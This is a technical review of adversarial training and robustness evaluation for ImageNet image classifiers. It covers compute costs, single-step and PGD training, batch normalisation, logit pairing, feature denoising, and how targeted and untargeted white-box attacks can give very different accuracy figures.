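Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass for each weight update, and each attack step adds another of each. Training with n attack steps therefore takes roughly n + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019).

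The early run that used the most compute was in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018). It trained for 110 epochs, or passes through the training set, with 30 attack steps per image. Ordinary training of that length would take about 141 million forward-backward passes, one for each image in each epoch. Each attack step adds another pass per image, so the total is 31 times as large, about 4.4 billion. If ordinary training took a day, this adversarial training would take about a month.

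Large budgets also tend to need more steps. Xie and colleagues used a step size of 1 and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, so moving a pixel value from its original value to the edge of the budget takes 16 steps, and moving it from one edge to the other takes 32. With a budget of 4, the same moves take 4 and 8 steps. Bigger steps reduce these counts but make the search coarser.

### Single-step training in 2016

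Kurakin and colleagues were the first to run adversarial training on ImageNet. They avoided most of this extra computation by using single-step attacks, which only double the computation needed for training. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on 50 machines. In every batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave those a lower weight in the loss. They also drew a new budget of up to 16/255 for each image, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only to perturbations of exactly that size.

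Their main training attack took one step toward the class the network considered least likely. The table shows the networks' accuracy under white-box attacks toward that class, with one step or up to 20. Clean accuracy was about 78% for both networks, and adversarial training lowered it by less than one point.

| Attack and network | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
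| One step, ordinary training | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, adversarial training | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step, ordinary training | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Multi-step, adversarial training | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The training almost eliminated the damage from single-step attacks but barely reduced the damage from multi-step ones. The network had learned to correctly classify the point that a single-step attack reaches, but a multi-step attack searches further and finds points that the network still misclassifies.

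(An untargeted multi-step attack in the same experiments left the adversarially trained network with 23.2% accuracy at 16/255. That attack must have been a weak one, since the targeted attack had already reduced accuracy to 1.5%.)

Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM images classified them more accurately than clean images, an effect Mądry and colleagues later saw on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images at 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step and the network can learn to identify the label from the resulting change. The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps or did not use the correct label. They advised against using FGSM with the correct label to measure robustness.

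However, label leaking does not explain why multi-step attacks succeeded. The network in the table failed against them even though it was trained on the least-likely-class attack, which does not leak labels.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation, did not improve robustness, and lowered clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Widening the network did make adversarial training work better in their experiments, but none of their networks came close to resisting multi-step attacks.

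### The first multi-step runs

Two years later, Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 with PGD on 53 Nvidia P100 GPUs, one per worker. Fifty workers supplied gradients and three served as backups. Training took about six days, or some 7,600 GPU-hours. The workers had to update the weights synchronously, because gradients sent independently were out of date by the time they arrived, and training converged poorly. Like Kurakin and colleagues, Kannan and colleagues mixed clean and adversarial images in each batch, which helped preserve clean accuracy.

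Xie and colleagues used 128 of the newer V100 GPUs. Their 30-step training took about 38 hours for a 101-layer ResNet and 52 hours for a 152-layer ResNet. The longer run comes to 6,656 GPU-hours, or about nine months on a single V100. Each batch held 4,096 images, all of them adversarial.

Kannan and colleagues' models later failed under stronger attacks, while Xie and colleagues' models held up much better against random-target attacks. The two projects differed in many ways, including network depth, the number of attack steps and the optimiser, but leaving clean images out of training turned out to matter a great deal.

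### Clean images and batch normalisation

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) tested this decision while holding everything else fixed. They trained 152-layer ResNets at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 with a 30-step attack, then measured accuracy under white-box attacks with random target classes and up to 2,000 steps.

| Training batches | Clean | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
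| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean and adversarial | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial, separate batch normalisation | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial, group normalisation | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

Removing the clean images from the training batches raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by 18.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by almost 16 points. The network trained on mixed batches had higher accuracy both on clean images and under the 10-step attack, so anyone who tested with only 10 steps would have picked the less robust method.

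Robust accuracy fell to 15.3% when Xie and Yuille removed 40% of the clean images, and it rose above the starting point only when they removed 60% or more.

Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a network's activations using the channel's mean and variance over the current batch. At test time, the network instead uses running averages of these statistics, collected during training. They hypothesised that clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions, so the statistics of a mixed batch describe neither well.

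Their remedy was to keep separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images while sharing all the other weights. The statistics of the two sets clearly differed, with larger means and variances for adversarial images. Using the adversarial set, the network was nearly as robust as one trained only on adversarial images. Using the clean set, the same network reached 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinary ResNet-152. The trade-off remains because whoever deploys the network cannot know whether an image is adversarial and has to choose one set in advance.

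The group normalisation result is the best evidence for their explanation. Removing clean images changes the training objective as well as the normalisation statistics, so the extra robustness could have come from putting less weight on clean accuracy. Group normalisation computes its statistics within each image, and with it robust accuracy rose to 39.0% even though the clean images stayed in the batch and the objective.

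Even with purely adversarial batches, the statistics used in training differed from those used at test time. Switching to the running averages for the last 10 epochs of training raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2% with no extra computation.

Xie and Yuille found that at a perturbation budget of 8/255, networks with ordinary batch normalisation stayed robust even when they trained on batches that mixed clean and adversarial images. They suggested that smaller perturbations leave the two kinds of image similar enough for one set of normalisation statistics to work for both.

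In the same experiments, cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 5 reduced robust accuracy from 20.9% to zero with mixed batches, but only from 39.2% to 35.9% with purely adversarial batches. In the purely adversarial case, clean accuracy also rose from 62.3% to 67.0%. By the earlier formula, the cut reduces computation from 31 times that of ordinary training to 6 times. Much of the early computation may therefore have been unnecessary, at least for robustness to random-target attacks.

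Depth helped too. Keeping the running-average trick and purely adversarial batches, Xie and Yuille trained still deeper ResNets:

| Layers | Clean | 2,000 steps, random target, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy in adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification were still too shallow for adversarial training. That seems right, but adding depth was an inefficient way to gain robustness, since quadrupling the number of layers added only 4.5 points.

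### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues wanted to bring the cost back down to that of ordinary training. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the pixels with little additional work. PGD training discards one or the other at every pass, and their method uses both:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives both gradients.
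3. Update the weights with the first gradient.
4. Move each value of the perturbation by ε in the direction of the second gradient's sign, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat on the same batch, m times in total. Then go on to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

The method divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. With m = 4, a 92-epoch run goes through the dataset only 23 times. The method has two other weaknesses. Each perturbation is slightly out of date because the weights change at the same time as the pixels. The first perturbation for every batch also comes from a different set of images.

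They trained a 50-layer ResNet in about 50 hours on one workstation with four P100 GPUs. Unlike the earlier groups, they trained and tested with untargeted attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, with each batch replayed four times (m = 4), clean accuracy was 64.4% and accuracy under a 100-step white-box PGD attack was 43.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 76.0% clean accuracy and 0.04% under the same attack. Replaying each batch twice gave 71.2% and 36.3%, while replaying it eight times gave lower accuracy than four on both measures.

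Despite its name, "free" training loses some accuracy. At 4/255, it reached 60.2% clean and 31.8% robust accuracy, compared with 64.1% and 36.3% for ordinary two-step PGD training, which took 174 hours. Free training of a 152-layer ResNet gave almost the same accuracies as the two-step run (64.4% and 36.0%) in about 120 hours, so it could still be the better use of a fixed amount of computing time.

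Free adversarial training scored slightly lower under stronger tests. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark at 4/255 in which a free-trained ResNet-50 had 60.0% clean accuracy and 28.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.1% and 34.9% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary adversarial training.

### Single-step training from a random start

A year after free training, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to the single-step attack that had failed in 2016. In *Fast is better than free*, they suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbations did not start from zero. Their method starts from a random point within the budget, takes one gradient step of 1.25ε, clips the result and trains on it.

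Suppose a pixel value is 100 and the budget is 4. FGSM moves it to 96 or 104 (unless the gradient is exactly zero), so the network never trains on the values in between. If a random start first puts the value at 98, a step of 5 takes it to 103 or to 93, which is clipped to 96. Over many images, the perturbations include many sizes within the budget.

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained at 8/255 and tested with an untargeted white-box PGD attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts. Starting the perturbation from zero gave 85.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A random start with a step of ε gave 85.3% and 44.0%, and raising the step to 1.25ε gave 83.8% and 46.1%. With a step of 2ε, every value of the perturbation ended up on the edge of the budget again, and robust accuracy fell back to zero.

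Each batch needs two backward passes, so an epoch takes twice as much computation as in ordinary training. The method saves time by using far fewer epochs, only 15 on ImageNet. To make this possible, Wong and colleagues borrowed several techniques from a competition in fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, half-precision arithmetic, and images that start small and grow during training.

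They compared the method with free training (m = 4) on the same machine, which had four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Both methods trained a ResNet-50, and the attack was again untargeted white-box PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

| Method | ℓ∞ budget | Clean | Robust | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| Single-step, random start | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
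| Free | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |
| Single-step, random start | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |

Some of the gap in hours comes from half precision, which would cut free training to 38.8 hours. Most of the rest comes from the shorter schedule, in which 15 epochs of two passes each make 30 passes per image, compared with 92 for free training. The single-step models trained faster but lost 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy.

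Wong and colleagues' results suggest that their single-step method is less effective than PGD training, although they described it as just as effective. With the same speed tricks, seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10 reached 82.5% clean and 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes. The single-step method took 12 minutes, but its robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower.

The single-step ImageNet runs used about 49 GPU-hours each, less than a hundredth of the largest run by Xie and colleagues. But they trained a much smaller network at a quarter of the perturbation budget or less, so they do not show that training at 16/255 would take little compute. Shafahi and colleagues tried budgets up to 7/255 and found robust models harder to train as the budget grew, and Wong and colleagues tested only 2/255 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Models can also lose their robustness suddenly during single-step training, a failure called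 catastrophic overfitting, which is more likely at larger budgets.

### What makes current training stable

By 2022, researchers were replacing ResNets with newer architectures. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. Both do well in ordinary training but can fail when trained adversarially from random weights.

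*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that exploding gradients at the start of training were one cause of failure on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A ViT ended up with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, and limiting the size of the gradient fixed this. Starting from a network trained on clean ImageNet images also raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

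Groups disagreed about data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training images to add variety. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, argued for very little of it. They used only basic changes such as flips and crops, increased the perturbation budget gradually at the start, and penalised large weights more heavily. On ImageNet at 4/255, this raised the AutoAttack accuracy of XCiT-S12, a small transformer, from 28.7% to 41.8%, with 72.3% clean accuracy. They suggested that heavy augmentation is too much because adversarial perturbations already make training hard. They chose these settings on a subset of 100 classes because the same search on the full dataset would have taken 2,632 hours on Google's TPU chips.

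Singh and colleagues showed that whether heavy augmentation works in adversarial training depends on the initial weights. Training a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed from random weights, but it worked from the first epoch when they started from a network fully trained on clean ImageNet images. Such a network is not robust at all, but its loss on clean images is already low, which makes the early stages of adversarial training easier. Starting from a network trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset gave no further benefit.

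They also changed the first layers, known as the stem. A standard ViT cuts the image into separate 16×16-pixel blocks, and ConvNeXt uses 4×4 blocks. A convolutional stem replaces this single step with a few small convolutions that shrink the image gradually.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for the two small models, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S. Robust accuracy is untargeted accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, measured on 5,000 validation images. Training used a two-step attack. Each row adds one change to the row above.

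| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, conv. stem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0 / 37.1 | 64.2 / 37.6 | 61.5 / 31.8 | 62.8 / 34.4 |
| Start from clean-trained network | 69.4 / 41.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 | 66.8 / 39.1 | 71.2 / 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.0 / 46.5 | 69.1 / 47.5 | 65.2 / 39.2 | 69.9 / 44.0 |
| 300 epochs | 72.4 / 48.6 | 72.7 / 49.5 | 69.2 / 44.0 | 72.5 / 48.1 |

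Together, the changes added 12.4 points of robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-T and 16.3 for ViT-S, and clean accuracy rose as well. The clean start helped every model. Heavy augmentation immediately gave ConvNeXt about 5 points but barely helped the ViT in 50 epochs. The ViT then gained more from the longer schedule. Because Singh and colleagues added the changes in a fixed order, the table cannot show what heavy augmentation or long training would do alone.

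The convolutional stem helped the ViT by 2.6 to 5.2 points and ConvNeXt by at most 1. The stem helped ConvNeXt mainly against a kind of attack that the model had not trained on. After 300 epochs, its accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2 was 48.4% with the stem and 38.0% without it.

Adding attack steps raised robust accuracy only slightly at this budget. For ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, a second step raised it from 46.4% to 47.5% with 50 epochs of training, and a third step raised it from 49.5% to 50.2% with 300 epochs. For a model three times as large, the third step added only 0.14 points. Singh and colleagues chose two steps as a good compromise.

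By the earlier formula, 50 epochs with a two-step attack take as many passes as 150 epochs of ordinary training, and 300 epochs take as many as 900. The 30-step runs of 2018 took as many passes as 3,410 ordinary epochs. At 4/255, training length and model size now account for more of the difference in compute between runs than the number of attack steps does.

Methods published in 2025 and 2026 have kept most of these choices. *Generalist++* (2025) reduced the training attack from 10 steps to 3 for its ImageNet experiments, and still gave the computation required as the reason adversarial training is uncommon on large datasets. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) used 10 steps on CIFAR-10 but followed Singh and colleagues on ImageNet, with 2 steps and 50 epochs. Mao and colleagues' toolkit defaults to 90 epochs with basic augmentation for convolutional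 networks and 300 epochs with heavy augmentation for transformers, both on eight GPUs. It also offers switchable batch normalisation to stop clean and adversarial statistics from mixing, much like Xie and Yuille's remedy.

The perturbation budget has not changed much either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four robust ImageNet models, all trained at 4/255. Three of them, including a large ConvNeXt, were trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation. Model and dataset sizes have changed more. AdvXL, a training method from 2024, limits the compute needed at larger scales by following a long, lightweight first stage with a short, compute-intensive second one.

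## Tests on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255

In 2018 and 2019, researchers reported robust accuracies on ImageNet ranging from 0.1% to about 56% at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Much of that range comes from differences between the attacks rather than between the networks. Some attacks took 10 steps and others 2,000, and some had to produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success for others. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are top-1 accuracies under white-box attacks.

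### Adversarial logit pairing

PGD training teaches a network that an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. It gives no sign that the altered photograph is closer to its own original than to any other cat. Kannan and colleagues thought that this information would help, and added it with a second loss term. They called the method adversarial logit pairing, and it minimises

J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) ).

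Here J is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch of m images, and f(xᵢ) and f(x̃ᵢ) are the logits for a clean image and its altered version. D penalises squared differences between the two, and λ is the weight of this penalty. If a clean photograph of a cat gets a logit of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", while the altered one gets 3 and 2, both predictions are correct, but the pairing term still penalises the drop of 3 in the "cat" logit. TRADES, which appeared a year later, uses a similar idea.

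Kannan and colleagues tested their networks with eight attacks and reported the lowest accuracy. Every attack targeted a wrong class, either a random one or the one with the lowest predicted probability. The strongest settings were a budget of 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and 10 steps. An Inception v3 network trained with PGD on mixed clean and adversarial batches had 3.9% accuracy. With logit pairing, accuracy was 27.9%, and a 101-layer ResNet reached 30.2%. The best earlier defence in their comparison, Kurakin and colleagues' single-step training, had 1.5%. Clean accuracy was about 72%.

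There was reason for caution even before anyone attacked the method, because ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, while the two edges of the budget are 32/255 apart. An attack that started too far from a successful perturbation could not reach it.

### Longer attacks on the released model

Four months after the method appeared, Engstrom and colleagues attacked a ResNet that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They ran their own implementation of PGD until it stopped making progress, for at most 1,000 steps. With random target classes at 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned the target class to 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 equally common classes.

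To find out why shorter attacks had failed, they plotted the loss around individual test images, with one axis along the sign of the gradient and the other along a random direction. Around some images, the logit-paired network had a lower and bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network. On a bumpy surface, the gradient reflects only the local slope and may not point toward higher loss further away. When they followed single attacks step by step, the attack on the logit-paired network needed more steps than the attack on an ordinary one, but it still succeeded. Logit pairing had slowed the attack without removing the adversarial examples, which is a mild case of gradient masking.

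Engstrom and colleagues also compared the training objective with the min-max objective of PGD training and found two differences. The released model's classification loss used only clean images, so altered images affected training only through the pairing term. The training attack also targeted a chosen wrong class, so it did not try to maximize the loss on the correct label.

(Their table lists 1.5% as the accuracy of ordinary PGD training. In Kannan and colleagues' own table that figure belongs to single-step training, and PGD training on mixed batches has 3.9%.)

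Kannan and colleagues accepted the result of this re-test but told Engstrom's group privately that the published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The difference in clean accuracy supports this. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, measured 49.0% for a released logit-pairing model, presumably the same one, compared with about 72% in the original paper. The re-test therefore broke the released model but left the 27.9% claim untested. However, nobody outside the original group could check that claim, and it was based on attacks of at most 10 steps.

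The second qualification is that pairing may add a little robustness when the network also trains on adversarial images, as Kannan and colleagues had recommended. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested this on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. They used a budget of 16/255, random target classes and 1,000 test images. The attack in the third column of the table took 10 steps of size 2. The attacks in the last two columns took 400 steps of size 4, from one random start and from 100 random starts respectively.

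| Training on Tiny ImageNet | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Logit pairing, released model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial images, with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| All adversarial images | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
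| All adversarial images, with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model, which Kannan and colleagues had pre-trained on full ImageNet, ranked first under the 10-step attack but below all four adversarially trained models under the strongest attack. Pairing added 4.1 points when half the training images were adversarial. When all the training images were adversarial, it added 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains came from real robustness or from a distorted loss surface that their attack had failed to overcome.

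Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that need less compute and no adversarial images. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of random pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both did surprisingly well in the original tests but failed in the re-test. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the logit-squeezing model's accuracy under Mosbach and colleagues' untargeted attack fell from 70.6% with the usual settings to 5.0% with more and larger steps and 10,000 random starts. For some images, only a few of those starts led to an adversarial example.

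Logit pairing may still help with non-adversarial image changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) reports that a released logit-pairing model for Tiny ImageNet changed its prediction 41% less often as noise, blur or weather effects gradually altered an image. No attacker optimised these changes, so the result is weak evidence about worst-case accuracy.

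### Feature denoising

Xie and colleagues began by comparing feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional network computes at each layer, for clean images and their altered versions. For a clean image, the strong activations were mostly on the object. For the altered version, they also appeared across irrelevant background, and the disturbance grew as the image passed through the layers. In one example, a faint change to the pixels filled a feature map with noise, and the network labelled a digital clock a space heater.

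Their remedy was to clean the feature maps in the middle of the network. The best version of their denoising block uses non-local means, an older technique for removing noise from photographs. It replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here xᵢ holds the features at position i, the weight w is larger for positions with similar features, and C makes the weights add up to one. If many parts of a feature map represent the same patch of sky, averaging them preserves their common features and cancels some of their differences. The block then passes the average through a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position, and adds the result to the original features. This calculation closely resembles attention in transformers.

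Averaging can also erase useful detail, so the last two parts of the block matter. Removing the 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and the network failed to train without the addition of the original features.

Xie and colleagues placed four of these denoising blocks in a 152-layer ResNet and trained it at 16/255 on adversarial images only. Both the training and the test attacks aimed at random target classes, and the attacker could compute gradients through the blocks. On all 50,000 validation images, the network had 65.3% clean accuracy, 55.7% accuracy under a 10-step attack and 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack. The same ResNet without the blocks had 62.3% clean accuracy, 52.5% under the 10-step attack and 39.2% under the 2,000-step attack. Accuracy barely changed between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so running the same attack for longer would probably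 have lowered it only slightly.

The denoising blocks therefore added about 3 points on each measure. Some of this gain came from the extra layers, because adding ordinary residual blocks also helped, though less than any of the denoising blocks did. In training on clean images, the denoising blocks made no significant difference, which fits the idea that they remove a disturbance that only adversarial images cause.

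The adversarial training itself mattered far more than the denoising. A 101-layer ResNet without any denoising kept 49.7% accuracy under the 10-step attack, compared with 30.2% for Kannan and colleagues' ResNet of the same depth. Training on purely adversarial batches, which avoids the problem with batch normalisation, probably accounts for part of that gap. Unlike the released logit-pairing model, these networks remained robust when the attack ran for 2,000 steps. By the end of 2018, PGD training appeared to work on ImageNet at 16/255, at least well enough to classify four in ten images correctly under attack.

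### The 2018 contest

A network based on the same method won the defence track of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. The organisers used a secret set of images similar to ImageNet and allowed alterations of up to 32/255, twice the budget that Xie and colleagues had trained for. An image counted towards the score only if the network classified it correctly under all 48 attacks that other teams had submitted. The winning network, a ResNeXt-101 with a denoising block after every residual block, scored 50.6%. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and the others scored below 10%.

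The network did better at 32/255 than comparable networks did at 16/255 because the contest was a black-box test. Without the network's weights, the attackers could not compute which changes would most reduce its accuracy, and had to rely on attacks transferring from other models.

Xie and colleagues' own tests show that defense is easier when the attacker does not know the network. They attacked the 152-layer ResNet with the five best methods from the previous year's contest, again at 32/255 and again counting an image as correctly classified only if it survived all five. Accuracy was 43.1% without denoising and 46.4% with four denoising blocks. Under the 2,000-step white-box attack, accuracy was lower, at 39.2% and 42.6%, even though that attacker had a budget of only 16/255 and had to hit a random target class. The winning contest network's accuracy under white-box attacks at 16/255 was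 56.0% with 10 steps but only 40.4% with 100, well below its contest score at twice that budget.

Requiring the network to withstand every attack makes a black-box test stricter, but the result still depends on which teams take part. The winner of the 2017 contest scored 0.04% against the five attacks and 13.4% after Xie and colleagues removed the two that hurt it most. The 2018 winner's score might also have been quite different with another set of 48 teams. Such results may matter to a defender who can keep the weights secret, but they do not estimate worst-case accuracy within the budget.

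### Untargeted attacks on the same networks

So far, all the white-box ImageNet results for Xie and colleagues' networks had used random target classes. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran an untargeted attack on the published 152-layer ResNets, with and without denoising, at the same budget of 16/255.

At every step, their attack tried to raise the highest logit among the wrong classes relative to the correct class's logit, so the targeted class could change during a run. Each run took 200 steps, with smaller steps towards the end, and used Adam, a standard optimiser, instead of the sign of the gradient. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly in all 20 runs from different random starts. Because this took so much computation, they tested only the first 1,000 images.

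The network without denoising kept 6.3% accuracy and the one with denoising kept 7.5%. Qin and colleagues also trained a network with their own method, which pushes the loss to be almost linear around each training image. That network kept 6.1%, and its clean accuracy was much lower, at 51.2%.

The table gathers the main white-box results on full ImageNet at 16/255. "PGD" means training on adversarial images only, except in the first row.

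| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack goal | Steps | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3, PGD on mixed batches | about 72% | Random or least likely class | Up to 10 | 3.9% |
| Inception v3, logit pairing, unreleased | about 72% | Random or least likely class | Up to 10 | 27.9% |
| ResNet, logit pairing, released | 49.0% | Random class | Up to 1,000 | 0.6% |
| ResNet, logit pairing, released | 49.0% | Untargeted | Up to 1,000 | 0.1% |
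| ResNet-152, PGD | 62.3% | Random class | 10 | 52.5% |
| ResNet-152, PGD | 62.3% | Random class | 2,000 | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152, PGD and denoising | 65.3% | Random class | 10 | 55.7% |
| ResNet-152, PGD and denoising | 65.3% | Random class | 2,000 | 42.6% |
| ResNet-152, PGD | 64.1% | Untargeted | 200, from 20 starts | 6.3% |
| ResNet-152, PGD and denoising | 66.8% | Untargeted | 200, from 20 starts | 7.5% |
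| ResNet-152, local linearity | 51.2% | Untargeted | 200, from 20 starts | 6.1% |

(The two published ResNets have slightly higher clean accuracy in the untargeted rows because Qin and colleagues used 1,000 images instead of 50,000. The 49.0% for the released logit-pairing model is Dong and colleagues' measurement.)

With 1,000 images, chance alone can shift a figure of this size by about 1.5 points either way. The last three rows therefore do not show that any of the three networks is more robust than the others, and denoising no longer has a clear advantage.

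The result for Qin and colleagues' method may understate what it can achieve. They report training for 55 epochs, but also say that they raised the budget from zero to 16/255 over 90 epochs. If both numbers are right, the budget had reached only about 10/255 when training ended.

These low figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues also ran an attack that targets every wrong class in turn, and at 8/255 it lowered one PGD-trained network's accuracy from 55.3% to 49.8%. They did not run it on ImageNet, where trying every class could take several days on 50 GPUs.

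Still, the networks had learned some robustness. An accuracy of 6.3% is far above the 0.1% of a constant prediction, while an ordinary ResNet-50 has almost no accuracy left under untargeted PGD at 2/255. The same difficulty appears on smaller datasets. Mosbach and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 16/255, and it had 65.7% clean accuracy but only 6.7% under their strongest untargeted attack, below the 10% that a constant prediction would score.

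### How 40% and 6% can both be true of one network

The 152-layer ResNet without denoising kept 39.2% accuracy in Xie and colleagues' test and 6.3% in Qin and colleagues' test. Neither group made a mistake. The gap arose because their attacks differed in several ways, the most important of which is surely the attacker's goal.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a Labrador a logit of 10 for "Labrador", 8 for "golden retriever" and −4 for "teapot", and an attacker with the full budget can change the gap between any two logits by up to 9. An untargeted attack succeeds easily because "golden retriever" is only 2 behind. An attack that must produce "teapot" fails because it has to close a gap of 14, and it may well leave "Labrador" on top, in which case the image counts as correct.

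Each random-target attack also tries only one of the 999 wrong classes. If an attacker could push a given photograph into any of 100 classes, a random target would be among them about one time in ten. An untargeted attack would succeed every time, because it needs only one reachable class. A network can therefore resist most random targets on most images and still have an adversarial example for nearly every image.

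Qin and colleagues also ran a random-target attack, but they reported its success rate, which is how often the network gave the target label. This rate was 40.0% for the network without denoising, 38.0% with denoising, and 43.8% for their own method. The 40.0% is easy to confuse with Xie and colleagues' accuracy of 39.2%. It implies that accuracy under the attack was at most 60%, which is consistent with Xie and colleagues' figure. Together, the two tests suggest that under a random-target attack the network without denoising gives the correct label on about 39% of images, the attacker's label on about 40%, and some other label on the remaining fifth. This split is approximate because the two groups used different attacks and different numbers of images.

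The agreement also helps to explain the drop to 6.3%. If Qin and colleagues' attack had simply been much stronger, it should also have reached nearly all of its random targets, but it reached only 40% of them. So most of the drop probably comes from counting any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

Which figure a defender should use depends on what counts as harm:

- If any wrong label is harmful, the untargeted accuracy of 6.3% is the relevant one.
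- If only one particular wrong label is harmful, and it has nothing to do with the image, the attacker's success rate of 40.0% is more informative. A third label is then a mistake but not a win for the attacker.

The accuracy of 39.2% falls between these two cases. Any wrong label counts as a failure, even if it isn't the target, but the attack was aimed only at the target label. The figure is useful for comparing training methods under a fixed protocol, as Xie and colleagues did, but much less useful for estimating how often the network would be right under attack. Even a targeted attacker is rarely limited to a randomly chosen label, and one who can choose between several useful labels or several images will pick an easy combination and succeed more than 40% of the time.

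Some of the untargeted errors must be confusions between similar classes, but Qin and colleagues did not report top-5 accuracy at 16/255, which would help show how many. Not all the errors seem to be of this kind, since one attack made the network label a bobsled as a washer. The alterations were visible at this budget, and Qin and colleagues doubted that 16/255 was a fair test.

The gap between the two kinds of attack exists at smaller budgets too. Qin and colleagues also trained a network with PGD at 4/255, and at that budget a random-target attack produced its target label on only 0.5% of images, while an untargeted attack reduced accuracy from 69.2% to 39.7%.

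### Results since 2019

A limited search of work from 2020 to 2026 found no reported accuracy under untargeted white-box attacks at 16/255 for an adversarially trained ImageNet network, though such results may exist. Most later papers test at RobustBench's budget of 4/255.

Such a figure is most likely to appear in a robustness curve, which plots accuracy against the budget. To draw one, researchers look for the smallest alteration that fools the network on each image. Accuracy at any budget is the share of images that require a larger alteration. If the smallest alterations for four images are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 20/255, accuracy is 75% at 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 16/255.

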